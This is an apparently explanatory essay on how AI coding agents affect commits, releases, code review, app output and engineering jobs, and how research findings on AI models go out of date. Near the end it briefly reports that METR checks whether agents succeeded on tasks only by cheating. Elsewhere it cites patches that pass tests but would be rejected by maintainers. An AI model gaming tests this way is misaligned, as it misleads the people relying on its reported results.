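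Total output probably rose by less than the percentages in the table, because they are averages over developers and give people who write little code as much weight as those who write a lot. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another from 100 to 110, their average gain is 55%, but their combined commits rise by only 11%. With interactive agents, commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active quarter.

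There is less evidence on releases than on commits, because Demirer and colleagues could use only developers who had issued a release in the weeks before adoption. Releases rose by 29% among developers who adopted Claude Code, but by about 1% or less among those who adopted GitHub's interactive agent or OpenAI's Codex. The tools may differ, or Claude Code may have attracted developers who were more likely to finish things. The study also covers only public projects, so it leaves out software that firms keep private, such as the billing service in the invoice button example.

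### Why eight times the code can add so little

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a "weak-link" model, in which the step that improves least limits the whole process. The model has six layers, from lines of code up to releases, and developers build each layer from the one below. At each step, people add work of their own, such as reviewing what the previous step produced or deciding whether it belongs in the product.

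Whether more code becomes more software depends on how well extra code can make up for a lack of human effort. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity of zero means that the two inputs are like left and right shoes, where extra left shoes are useless on their own. The higher the elasticity, the more easily one input can replace the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25, which is fairly close to zero and suggests that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort.

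If the amount of code arriving at one step grows by a factor of A while human effort there stays the same, the output of that step grows by a factor of

[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

Here σ is the elasticity, and θ is the weight of the incoming code relative to human effort. With an elasticity of 0.25, ρ is −3. Suppose, purely for illustration, that code and human effort have equal weights, so θ is 0.5. Eight times as much code, roughly what interactive agents produced, then gives

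[0.5 × 8^(−3) + 0.5]^(−1/3) ≈ 1.26

Output rises by 26%. With unlimited code, the first term falls to zero, and output still rises by 26% to the nearest percent. Doubling the code raises output by 21%, so most of the gain comes from the first doubling. After that, the people at this step limit output.

Demirer and colleagues estimate from the autocomplete data that the weight is 0.75 rather than 0.5. One step could then yield up to 59% more output, but the code has to pass through five steps, and each absorbs part of the gain. With these estimates, the 228% more code that came with autocomplete should lead to about 9% more releases, which is close to the measured 10%. However, the researchers chose both parameters to fit this same pattern, and they describe the model as highly stylised.

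Interactive agents are a more interesting test of the model because its parameters were not chosen to fit them. If agents only wrote code, the model would again predict about 9% more releases, since even unlimited code would barely increase releases further. The measured gain was 20%, so the limit the model implies for autocomplete did not hold for the next generation of tools. Agents apparently also help with later steps, such as preparing commits or summarising changes for a reviewer.

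The weak-link model also keeps human effort at each step fixed, so nobody who saves time on writing spends it on reviewing. Amdahl's law instead assumes that people can move freely to whatever work is left. In the invoice button example, the only colleague who may approve billing changes reads pull requests on Thursdays. The weak-link model describes this firm well for the first few weeks after its developers get an agent. If the firm then trains two more people to approve billing changes, Amdahl's law describes it better. Because the elasticity was measured within 30 weeks of adoption, it probably makes the bottleneck look more permanent than it is.

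### More apps, but no more use of them

Even after a release, somebody has to want the software. Demirer and colleagues counted new apps in four online stores. Apple's App Store gained 30,000 to 50,000 a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. New apps on Google Play had been declining for years, then recovered modestly from 42,000 a month in January 2025 to about 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, had no such rise.

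They then added up how much use each month's new apps got in their first three months, counting ratings in Apple's store and downloads in the other two stores with usage data. The total did not rise in any of the three stores. This result covers only new apps, so it does not show whether people use software more or less overall, or whether AI has improved the apps they already had.

Demirer and colleagues go further and argue that the extra apps did not give people a better choice. If they had, more of them should have found at least a small audience. But the share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

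That argument is too strong, because the number of apps that find an audience can rise even as their share falls. Suppose a store goes from 40,000 new apps a month to 80,000, while the share that get at least ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%. The number of such apps then rises from 8,400 to 11,200. Some users may well have switched to an app that suits them better. An app that someone builds for her running club can also be a success with six users, although it would count as a failure in the study.

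The study cannot show whether the new apps were poor or people never came across them. Better models or more careful developers might help if the apps were poor, but if people have no attention to spare for new apps, the limit will remain however well AI writes and reviews code.

### Completed work at 718 firms

Most professional developers work on software that never appears in an app store. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms that use Jellyfish, a service that tracks the work of engineering teams. Their data cover about 700,000 workers from January 2021 to March 2026 and include code, task lists and calendars.

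Chen and Stratton used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change over time at firms that adopted AI with the change at firms that had not yet adopted it. If code output grew by 40% at the adopters and by 10% at the others over the same months, the estimated effect of AI would be 30 percentage points. This estimate is valid only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without AI. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because firms take very different lengths of time to get a new tool through security checks and legal approval, for reasons that have little to do with how fast they are growing.

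Chen and Stratton found that after firms adopted coding agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. These gains are far smaller than those measured on GitHub, partly because the study covered whole firms, including engineers who hardly used the agents. Lines of code had risen by about 12% with earlier AI assistants, but that increase could have been due to chance.

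Completed work did not rise significantly after either kind of tool arrived. Chen and Stratton counted the tasks that teams marked as resolved, which normally happens once the code is in use. They also counted the larger projects those tasks belong to. The count could miss a gain if each task had become bigger, so they trained a model to predict how long a task would take an engineer. They found no evidence that tasks had grown.

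A finding of "no significant rise" is compatible with a small rise. The estimates for agents were slightly positive, and they rule out only an increase of more than 12%. Completed work clearly did not keep up with the 30% increase in code, but it may have risen by 5% or 10%, which would be worth a great deal to a firm with hundreds of engineers.

Amdahl's law would also predict a gain of about that size. If coding takes 30% of the time and becomes 30% faster, total output should rise by about 7%, even if review works as smoothly as before. The small gain in completed work therefore does not by itself show that AI has created a new bottleneck.

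The reviews themselves provide better evidence for a bottleneck. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. More code alone would make pull requests wait longer, but it would give reviewers no obvious reason to send back a larger share of them. The extra revisions suggest that the code was also worse, or at least harder to judge, which fits METR's finding that maintainers would reject many patches that pass the tests. Better models could ease that part of the problem even if reviewers don't read any faster.

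Jellyfish had earlier announced a preliminary version of the research, covering about 500 companies, and said that code quality did not seem to be suffering. Jellyfish sells its tracking service to firms that want to know whether their AI tools are paying off, but it checked the August manuscript only for confidential information and did not review the findings.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

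In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a target of using AI to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year. The company did not limit their spending on AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

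The average developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Part of that increase would probably have happened without AI. When He and colleagues compared developers with coworkers in the same month whose AI use had not changed, their preferred estimate was that AI increased pull requests by 46%. Two other methods put the average effect of adoption at 14% and 18%, and neither result was statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with time, but the size of AI's effect is still much less certain than the size of the overall increase.

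The study found little sign that people had split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Longer working hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. Pull requests that fixed bugs increased 2.6 times, compared with 2.1 times for those that added features. Developers may have been fixing old bugs that nobody had had time for, or repairing code that AI had just written. The study did not have the data to tell which.

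Even real pull requests are only an intermediate step toward software that reaches customers. In Demirer and colleagues' results for interactive agents, a 65% increase in pull requests accompanied a 20% increase in releases, and nobody has measured how much more the company's customers received. The increase in pull requests also depended heavily on the age of the code. Adopting AI raised the number of pull requests by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and that smaller increase could have been chance. A ten-year-old billing service would be in the older group.

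The company's review process changed more than its code did. Pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

People did more reviewing in total, but the share of pull requests they commented on fell because the number of pull requests grew much faster. For every 100 pull requests the company used to handle, it now handled 310. People commented on about 39 of the original 100 and about 65 of the 310. The number that no person looked at rose from 11 to about 99.

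Pull requests with the AI label also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than others of similar size by the same developer in the same month. They received 9% more comments but did not go through more rounds of revision, unlike the code changes in Chen and Stratton's firms. He and colleagues take this to mean that reviewers were paying closer attention, not that the code needed more rework.

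None of this led to an obvious fall in quality. The share of pull requests that developers later reversed stayed about the same. But developers reverse a change only after noticing a problem. If the invoice button let customers download each other's invoices, the fault might go unnoticed for a year and would not appear in these figures until then. The evidence therefore rules out a sudden collapse in quality better than a slow build-up of hidden faults.

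A larger study at Microsoft found a smaller effect. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, looked at engineers who began using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI, two agents that developers run by typing commands, in early January 2026. These engineers merged 24% more pull requests than a forecast based on colleagues who used neither tool, with a plausible range of 14.5% to 33.7%. Microsoft's engineers already had other AI tools in their code editors, so the 24% measures only what the new agents added, and the total effect of AI may be larger.

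The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, but that difference could easily be chance, so the gain did not clearly fade. As a check, Murphy-Hill and colleagues repeated the analysis as if the tools had arrived three months earlier and found almost no effect, as they should have. However, the engineers had chosen to adopt the tools in the first week, so they may have been unusually keen or about to start a busy project. The researchers also acknowledge that they work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and owns GitHub. Neither their count of merged pull requests nor He and colleagues' figures measure how much more software reached customers.

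### Practice, better models or less review

If review holds back output only because developers and firms are still learning, the gains should grow with experience. They did at the company He and colleagues studied, where pull requests rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and had roughly doubled after nine months. The essay *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* argues more generally for patience, drawing on the "productivity J-curve", the idea that a major new technology can at first lower measured productivity because firms spend time reorganising and training before the benefits appear.

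Better models could produce the same pattern. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 both came out during the study by He and colleagues, who could not separate the effect of new models from that of practice. As a check, they tested a fictitious model release in August 2025, and it seemed to have as large an effect as the real ones. Demirer and colleagues have somewhat better evidence from developers who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks. These developers' extra commits fell and then levelled off over several months, even as they gained practice, and rose sharply when Opus 4.5 came out. Better models explain this more easily than practice does. But this evidence is about commits, and a better model that only writes more code could make the queue for review longer.

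Studies of open-source projects that find fast merging may not rule out a queue of code waiting for review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compared pull requests from five agents with human-written ones. On average, projects merged all five agents' pull requests faster, even though those from four of the agents drew more comments. Developers may be giving agents the easier jobs, and the study suggests this as a reason why Codex's pull requests were merged fastest.

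A pull request can also merge quickly because nobody else reviews it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of the merged pull requests people produced with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Many open-source projects have only one or two active developers, who may see no need for a second opinion. A short time to merge is therefore poor evidence that review has become easier.

AI may not be the reason people review less. Awan (2026) studied 669 developers before and after they began working with agents, and found that their reviews became faster, less detailed and more lenient. But the reviews of 228 developers in repositories where agents were not active changed in the same way, so Awan attributes the change to a broader trend. Such a trend could also explain He and colleagues' figures, which describe one company's reviews over time with no other company for comparison.

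In Awan's comparison, developers in repositories with no visible agents may still be using AI privately, for example by asking a chatbot to review a colleague's code. If many do, the broader trend is itself partly an effect of AI, and the comparison leaves that part out. Demirer and colleagues took their comparison group from the previous year because of this problem. Awan also found that developers who worked with agents wrote much longer descriptions of their changes and tested slightly more, so they had not simply become careless.

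Having AI review the code as well may not save people any work. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) examined projects that turned on GitHub's AI reviewer. Afterwards, their maintainers handled about 10% more pull requests, with about 14% more comments on each. Contributors submitted more at first, and other automated tools kept submitting more and larger changes. However, the projects merged people's pull requests sooner. The AI reviewer seems to have helped the projects get through more work while giving the maintainers more to do.

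Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that researchers expect AI to ease these bottlenecks as it improves. That seems likely for much of the work, since interactive agents have already raised releases by about twice as much as we would expect from the extra code alone. The company that He and colleagues describe also got around its bottleneck within months, largely by letting more code through without a person reading it. Firms can do that quickly for internal dashboards. For payments or medical records, they will probably keep human reviewers until they have good evidence that an AI reviewer catches the faults that matter, which stable reversal rates at one company don't provide.

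### What has happened to jobs

If firms had turned all the extra code into extra output, they might have needed fewer engineers for the same work. Chen and Stratton found no significant effect of AI on employment. For all staff at the firms that adopted agents, they can rule out a fall of more than 2.9%. For engineers, they can rule out only a fall of more than 13.8%, so these firms could have lost 13 of every 100 engineers because of AI without contradicting the study. The result is good evidence against mass layoffs across whole firms up to March 2026, but much weaker evidence that engineers' jobs were safe.

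Comparing firms also misses anything that affects all of them at once. If every firm hires fewer engineers because it expects AI to improve, the adopters will look no different from the rest, but the effect would show up in national employment figures. Crane and Soto (2026) used these figures in *AI and Coder Employment* and found that employment growth in programming-intensive occupations had slowed sharply since ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Weakness in the industries that employ coders did not explain the slowdown, so something seems to have affected coders in particular.

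The gains from AI seem too small to have reduced the need for coders as early as late 2022 and 2023, when developers had autocomplete and chatbots. Demirer and colleagues estimate that autocomplete raised releases by only 10%. Firms had also hired heavily during the pandemic, and borrowing became more expensive in 2022. Either could have affected programmers more than their colleagues in the same industry. Employers may also have cut hiring in anticipation of AI.

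The dispute is sharpest over young workers. A policy brief from Stanford's institute for economic policy research (SIEPR) describes a study of records from the payroll company ADP by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. They found that employment of young workers in jobs exposed to AI fell behind, while employment of older workers in the same jobs held steady or grew. They compare the young workers to canaries in a coal mine. According to the brief, other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022.

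The difference between age groups is harder to explain by a general slump in technology, which should have affected older workers too. But firms that need to save money often stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, and a hiring freeze hurts first-time job seekers most. The 2022 starting date raises the same problem here as it does for coders in general. The figures for individual occupations also come only from firms that stayed in ADP's records for all five years, which leaves out companies founded after that period began. If new companies hire many of the young people that older ones no longer hire, the gap is smaller than it looks.

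Chen and Stratton's result is consistent with a real gap. Suppose a firm has 100 engineers, ten of them in their first job, and stops replacing these ten as they are promoted or leave. It ends up with 90 engineers and no beginners. Their study cannot rule out a 10% fall, so it could have missed even the complete disappearance of entry-level jobs at such firms. Separating the effect of AI from that of a hiring freeze would require each firm's employment records by age and the date it adopted agents.

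## How quickly findings about AI go out of date

Most studies of AI coding tools describe tools that developers have since replaced. METR's first trial used models from 2024 and early 2025, and the records in Chen and Stratton's study of firms stop in March 2026. Such results become misleading when someone treats a finding about a particular model, date and set-up as a finding about AI now.

To judge how current a finding about AI is, a reader has to distinguish four dates: when a company released the model, when researchers tested it, when they published the result, and when somebody cited it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest model that most developers in METR's trial used, came out in February 2025. The trial ran from February to June, and METR published the result in July. *Experienced software developers assumed AI would save them a chunk of time* (Rogelberg, 2026), a Fortune article from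 the following January, presented it as a recent study. A reader who went only by the article's date would have thought the tools were almost a year newer than they were.

Findings about AI also go out of date quickly outside software. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* describes an Oxford study which found that AI often gave people wrong health advice. The study tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, but by the time Axios wrote about it, ChatGPT was using GPT-5.2.

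### What an ECI point means

To measure how far behind a model is, researchers need a scale that covers both old and new models. A single benchmark doesn't work for long because, according to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to become too easy within one to three years. Almost every new model would now get full marks on a test that suited the models of 2023.

The ECI gets around this by linking 41 benchmarks, as Epoch AI explains. It uses item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each test-taker at the same time. In its simplest form, the method assumes that

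expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−(c − d))

where c is the model's capability and d is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark. A middling model scores 88% on the same benchmark and 50% on a hard one. A new model scores 73% on the hard one. The formula puts the middling model two units above the old one, and the new model one unit above the middling one. The new model is thus three units above the old one, although the two were never tested on the same benchmark. Epoch then rescales the units so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

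Epoch AI says that scores on its index are meaningful only when comparing models. In theory, a rise from 140 to 150 is as impressive as one from 100 to 110, but other measures need not rise in proportion. When Epoch launched the index, a five-point increase corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. The scores are also imprecise. Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8, so a lead of one or two points means little.

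Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The best score among models without this ability had risen by only 6 points a year. These rates can be used to convert a gap in points into a rough number of months.

### How far studies trail the best models

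*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) used the ECI to measure how far academic research lags behind the best publicly available models. The September 2026 version started with 112,303 records that matched words such as "ChatGPT" or "large language model", nearly all published between January 2022 and April 2026. An AI model read the titles and abstracts and picked out 18,574 papers that had tested a named model on a practical task. The study then compared the most capable model each paper had tested with the most capable model available to the public at the time of the test.

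They could do this for 12,668 papers. The median paper had tested a model 10.45 points behind the best one, which is about nine months of progress at 14 points a year. If five points still correspond to a doubling of the time horizon, the best model could handle tasks about four times as long as the tested model could.

The gap also grew by 4.07 points with each year of publication, equivalent to another three and a half months of progress. Researchers were moving to newer models, but too slowly to keep up. The best available score rose by about 12.5 points a year over roughly the same period, so the scores of the models in these papers must have risen by about eight points a year. In early 2026, papers still relied most often on GPT-4o, which dates from May 2024.

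About half of the abstracts (an estimated 52.5%) drew conclusions about AI or language models in general instead of the model tested. The estimate corrects for the AI reader's mistakes using papers that two people also classified. Using only one person's classifications would give 50.2% or 58.6%, depending on the person. The odds that an abstract would make such a general claim rose by 23% a year.

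An overly general claim in a paper's abstract can do more harm than testing an old model. Gringras and Salahshoor imagine a study that tests GPT-4o mini without reasoning or tools and concludes that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. In the news, the headline becomes "AI fails at clinical diagnosis", and a doctor who reads only that cannot tell which model failed.

### How large the gap really is

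The nine-month figure is much less certain than the sample size suggests, because most papers do not give the date the model was tested. Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could read gave one. For the rest, they assumed testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. The table shows how the median gap changes with this assumption.

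| Assumed time from test to publication | Median gap (ECI points) | At 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.84 | 13 months |
| 180 days | 10.45 | 9 months |
| 365 days | 3.83 | 3 months |

The gap is smaller if the test took place earlier, because fewer better models existed then. Among the 746 papers that stated their test date and had tested a model with an ECI score, the median gap was only 3.52 points, or about three months. That is close to the gap for a one-year delay between testing and publication. One explanation is that researchers choose fairly up-to-date models but usually test them much more than 180 days before publication.

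The papers that give a date may also be unusual. A date appeared in 28% of medical papers but 5% of coding papers. The papers with readable full texts were more often from 2023 and 2024, and the median gap for all papers from 2024 was only 2.21 points. Applying the 180-day assumption to the same 746 papers would separate these explanations. If their median gap rose to about ten points, the assumption would explain the difference, whereas a gap still near 3.5 would mean that these papers are unusual.

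The delay matters less to someone reading a new paper, who wants to know how far behind the model is on the day of publication. The first row of the table gives a rough estimate of 13 months. If the reader cites the paper a year later, the model will be more than two years behind.

The assumed 180-day delay between testing and publication probably also distorts the comparison between journal articles and preprints, which researchers post online without waiting for peer review. The median gap was 12.63 points for journal articles and 2.91 for preprints. Preprints usually appear sooner after a test, so using the same delay for both makes preprints look more up to date than they were and journal articles less so.

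Also, 2,659 papers mentioned "ChatGPT" without saying which version. Gringras and Salahshoor counted these as GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023. When they instead assumed the best model OpenAI offered in ChatGPT at the time, the median gap for the whole sample fell to 2.21 points. When they left these papers out, it was 7.49. The full texts suggest that the first assumption often underrates the model tested and the second often overrates it. Of 189 papers whose full text named the model, 119 used a better one than GPT-3.5 Turbo. But of 75 tests run after GPT-4o came out, 46 used an older model.

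Published studies trailed the best models under every assumption tested, and the gap kept growing whichever delay was assumed. The evidence for a lag is therefore strong, but the median lag at the time of testing could be anything from a couple of months to about a year.

### Older models, cheaper models and weak set-ups

A study can fall behind even if it tests a model on the day it comes out, because a more capable model may already be available. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released both GPT-5, which scores 150, and the much smaller GPT-5 nano, which scores 141.1. Choosing GPT-5 nano to save money meant giving up almost nine points, or nearly eight months of progress. GPT-5.5 Instant came out 12 days after GPT-5.5 in the spring of 2026 and scores 15 points lower.

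Gringras and Salahshoor therefore distinguish the lag caused by using an older model from the lag caused by using a cheaper one. They count the second kind only if a better model from the same family came out within 90 days of the tested one. Among the 4,014 papers that met this condition, the median loss was 12.63 points. But 2,588 of them involved the same pair, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which the database lists as exactly 90 days apart. OpenAI's own date for GPT-4 makes the gap 91 days, which excludes the pair and cuts the median to 8.54 points. The 12.63-point figure therefore reflects this one pair of models more than researchers' habits.

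The remaining problem is weak elicitation, or failing to give a model the prompts, tools, reasoning settings and retries that would get its best performance. The ECI gap does not capture this, and papers contain little information about it. Among papers on models capable of reasoning whose full text was available, 21.2% specified whether reasoning was on. Only 5.6% of those on models capable of using tools specified whether the model had access to any.

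To illustrate how these problems can combine, Gringras and Salahshoor start from Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified and lower it in nine steps. Switching off reasoning keeps 90% of the score, a cheaper model keeps 88% of what is left, a poorer scaffold (the program that feeds the model files and carries out its commands) keeps 53%, and taking away tools keeps 69%. Together, these four steps leave

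0.90 × 0.88 × 0.53 × 0.69 ≈ 0.29

of the original score. Five more steps bring this down to 0.12, or a score of 9.9%.

The calculation can't support the claim that academic studies find only 12% of what AI can do, because only three of its nine factors come from direct measurements on the benchmark, and each of those also involves a change of model. The "scaffold" step, for example, replaces Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scores about 12 points lower on the ECI. By the fourth step, the model has changed from Opus 4.6 to GPT-4o, a drop of about 26 points. Much of the apparent effect of a poor set-up may therefore come from using an older model.

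Multiplying the factors also assumes that they are independent, meaning that losing tools removes the same share of successes whether or not reasoning is on. On that assumption, a model that loses both keeps 0.90 × 0.69, or 62%, of its successes. But a model that can't run its code may compensate by reasoning carefully, and one that can't reason for long may compensate by running the code and trying again. A model that loses both can't compensate in either way, and might keep only 40%. If instead every task that needs long reasoning also needs tools, losing both would reduce successes no more than losing tools alone, and the model would keep 69%.

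Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge the independence problem and the changes of model, and offer the 0.12 only as an illustration. It still shows how quickly small losses compound. If nine independent choices each keep 90% of a model's performance, together they keep only 39%.

### An old model can still give the right answer

Gringras and Salahshoor also state the main objection to drawing conclusions from the gap they report: "Distance from the frontier is not distance from truth." They did not repeat any of the studies with better models, so they do not know how many findings would change.

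Some findings would probably still hold for newer models. Suppose a 2024 study found that GPT-4 could not tell which customers may download an invoice, because the firm had never written the rule down. A model that scores 30 points higher on the ECI would still have to ask someone. If GPT-4 had failed because it lost track of a long file, a newer model might well succeed. The ECI gap would be the same in both cases, so readers can use it to decide which results to check again, but not to determine which are wrong.

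Optimistic findings also go out of date. Gringras and Salahshoor expected negative conclusions to come from models further behind the frontier, but found no significant difference. In software, the best-known favourable result, the 56% gain with Copilot in Peng and colleagues' trial, is more than two years older than METR's finding of a slowdown. Someone who ignores METR's result because the tools were old should also ignore the Copilot result.

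### Which findings age fastest

A finding can go out of date as soon as something it depends on changes. "The model cannot do X" depends almost entirely on the model, and one reliable success overturns it. The curl maintainer's complaint about AI-written bug reports, for example, stayed accurate for about three months. A demonstration that AI can do something lasts longer, because later failures do not undo it. The Bun port will still be evidence in 2030 that AI can do such work, although its $165,000 cost will probably no longer be typical.

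Estimates of how much time AI saves depend on the model, developers' practice, and the tasks they choose. All three can change within a year, and METR's estimate for its returning developers changed from a slowdown to a speedup in less time than that.

Findings about review depend more on staff and rules, such as a rule that only one person may approve changes to the billing code, and a new model does not change these directly. But the size of the effect can still change quickly. Demirer and colleagues' model implied a limit on releases for autocomplete, and that limit no longer held for the next generation of tools.

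Incentives probably change even more slowly. Whichever model is newest, its seller benefits if people believe it is good, and an executive who wants to cut costs benefits from being able to blame AI.

It is harder to tell whether findings about developers' self-assessment are out of date. Developers still can't compare their time on the same task with and without AI, so their estimates of the time it saves still deserve suspicion unless backed by measurement. But the size of the error, about 40 percentage points in METR's first trial, may have changed since then.

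Even findings about people can depend on the model. Axios reported that the wrong advice in the Oxford health study came mostly from how people asked their questions. That may not hold for a newer model, which might ask about symptoms that patients forgot to mention. Researchers would have to test the newer model with real users to know.

### METR's slowdown as a test case

METR's 2025 result shows how a good experiment can become outdated evidence. The table uses Epoch AI's scores to compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 141.8, with the best model available at each date.

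| Event | Best model at the time | Lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet (ECI points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release, February 2025 | o1 | 0.9 |
| End of METR's trial, June 2025 | o3-pro | 5.7 |
| Fortune's story, January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 13.3 |
| A citation in August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 20.7 |

At the start of METR's trial, the developers taking part could use a Claude model that scored within a point of the world's best on the ECI, so METR did not pick a weak model to make AI look bad. Claude may have been even closer to the top in coding, since the ECI measures general ability. Most of the gap between that model and today's best opened after the trial ended.

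In a progress report that summer, METR (2025) called the result a snapshot of early-2025 AI in one particular setting. Rogelberg kept that caveat. She named the models and wrote that the study measured one moment in time and that later tools might help developers more. But she also called the study "recent", and only a note at the end mentions that an earlier version of her story had appeared in July 2025. Fortune had since added newer material, including a report from August, so nothing at the top would have told readers that the main finding was half a year old.

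The story also describes the developers as having five years of experience on average, but five years was how long they had worked on those particular projects. Readers who assume the developers were five years into their careers would apply the slowdown to the wrong group.

METR (2026) said in February that AI was probably helping developers more by then, but this update seems to have spread more slowly than the original finding. One blogger remembered the slowdown as having been "all over the place" and came across the correction only later (*An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*). Others misread the update, including Michels and colleagues in their review and the people whose posts Bowley corrected. The original finding was one number with a clear direction, which is much easier to repeat than a correction that comes with several reasons not to trust its size.

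People can still cite the 2025 trial if they date it. It shows, for example, that anyone who said at the time that AI was obviously speeding up experienced developers had not measured it. But someone who writes in late 2026 that "AI makes developers 19% slower" is describing tools that METR never tested and ignoring METR's later opinion.

### When there is always a newer model

Some enthusiasts go too far the other way and use caution about dates to dismiss any negative result once a better model has come out. Between September 2024 and June 2026, 13 models in turn had the best ECI score, so the lead changed about every 53 days. Three models took the lead while METR's trial was still running. If a newer model is enough to dismiss a result, the enthusiasts' claim can't be tested, because no careful trial can finish before a better model comes out.

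An old result is weaker evidence about a new model, but it is still evidence. METR found that maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests. A newer model may have cut that share to a third or a tenth, but assuming it is now zero is a much stronger claim than the old study made, and no measurement supports it.

Newer models are also not better at everything, as Claude Opus 4.7's drop on the MRCR benchmark showed. Grok 4.3 Beta, from April 2026, scores three ECI points lower than Grok 4.20, from February, although their intervals overlap. Someone who cites a newer model therefore has no argument until they say what it does better.

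Dismissing older studies would also mean that most of the evidence comes from the companies that sell the models. They can test a model before its release, while independent researchers have to wait for it to come out, run the study and get it through peer review. Julia Powles, a law professor at UCLA, told Axios that peer-reviewed studies are needed because the only checks on the development of AI systems are inside the firms themselves.

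### What a critic and an enthusiast each owe

A critic should at least say what was tested and when. An invented example would be "In March 2026, GPT-5.4, with reasoning on and permission to run the tests, left out the ownership check in 14 of 20 attempts at an invoice button." This claim can't go out of date in the same way as "AI can't be trusted with billing code", because it is only about the model tested. Other people can also see exactly what to repeat. If a later model leaves out the check in two of 20 attempts, the critic was still right about March but has to update the warning.

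Gringras and Salahshoor propose a checklist of 13 such details for academic papers. They would have journals reject a paper without review if it didn't state the exact model version, whether its claim is about the best AI or a particular product, and, where relevant, whether reasoning was turned on. Stating all this would take about two sentences. Their paper doesn't list the test date as essential, although a separate specification of the same checklist does. It would make sense to require the date as well, because missing dates mean their own median gap could be anywhere from about 4 to 15 points.

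A critic who tests a cheap model should explain why. There may be a good reason, since the best models are expensive to test and many people use the free ones. A study of the free version of ChatGPT is useful to people who rely on it, as long as the abstract names that version instead of referring only to "AI".

Critics should also repeat their tests when they can, even small ones. A developer who kept the instructions and code for the 20 invoice attempts could run them on a new model in an afternoon, though she should keep them private so that they don't end up in training data. Large trials are harder to repeat, as METR's second one showed, and METR expects to keep redesigning its methods as models improve. When a re-run produces no usable result, a critic can only give the old result with its date and say that the current figure is unknown.

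Enthusiasts should give the same details about their successes, including how many attempts failed. When they reject an old result, they should name the model they think overcomes the problem and show it doing the same task. If they have not tested it, they can make a dated prediction instead, for example that by June 2027 maintainers will accept a new model's patches as often as human ones. They should also specify beforehand which model, which projects and how many patches will count. If the maintainers turn down half of the patches again, the enthusiasts should accept the result, even if a better model came out the week before.

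## Weighing present ability against projected trends

A manager at the billing company deciding whether to merge an agent's pull request needs to know what agents can do now. To decide whether to start a two-year training programme for new engineers, she needs to know what agents will be able to do when the trainees finish, which nobody can measure yet. Most attempts to predict this start from METR's time horizon.

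### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures these time horizons. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and computer security, and a program can score the results. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable timing, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR looks for attempts that succeeded only by cheating.

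METR then fits a logistic curve to the agent's results, which describes how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × log2(h / t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and a sets how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the chance of success is 50%. Suppose h is 12 hours and a is 0.7. Halving 12 hours twice gives three hours, so the agent's chance of completing a three-hour task is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.4)), or about 80%. On a 48-hour task it is about 20%. This agent's 80% horizon is therefore about three hours, a quarter of its 50% horizon.

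A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The agent's even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, so its chance on a particular task can be higher or lower. On METR's tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, which are the only ones where trying again helps.

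### The series and its doubling times

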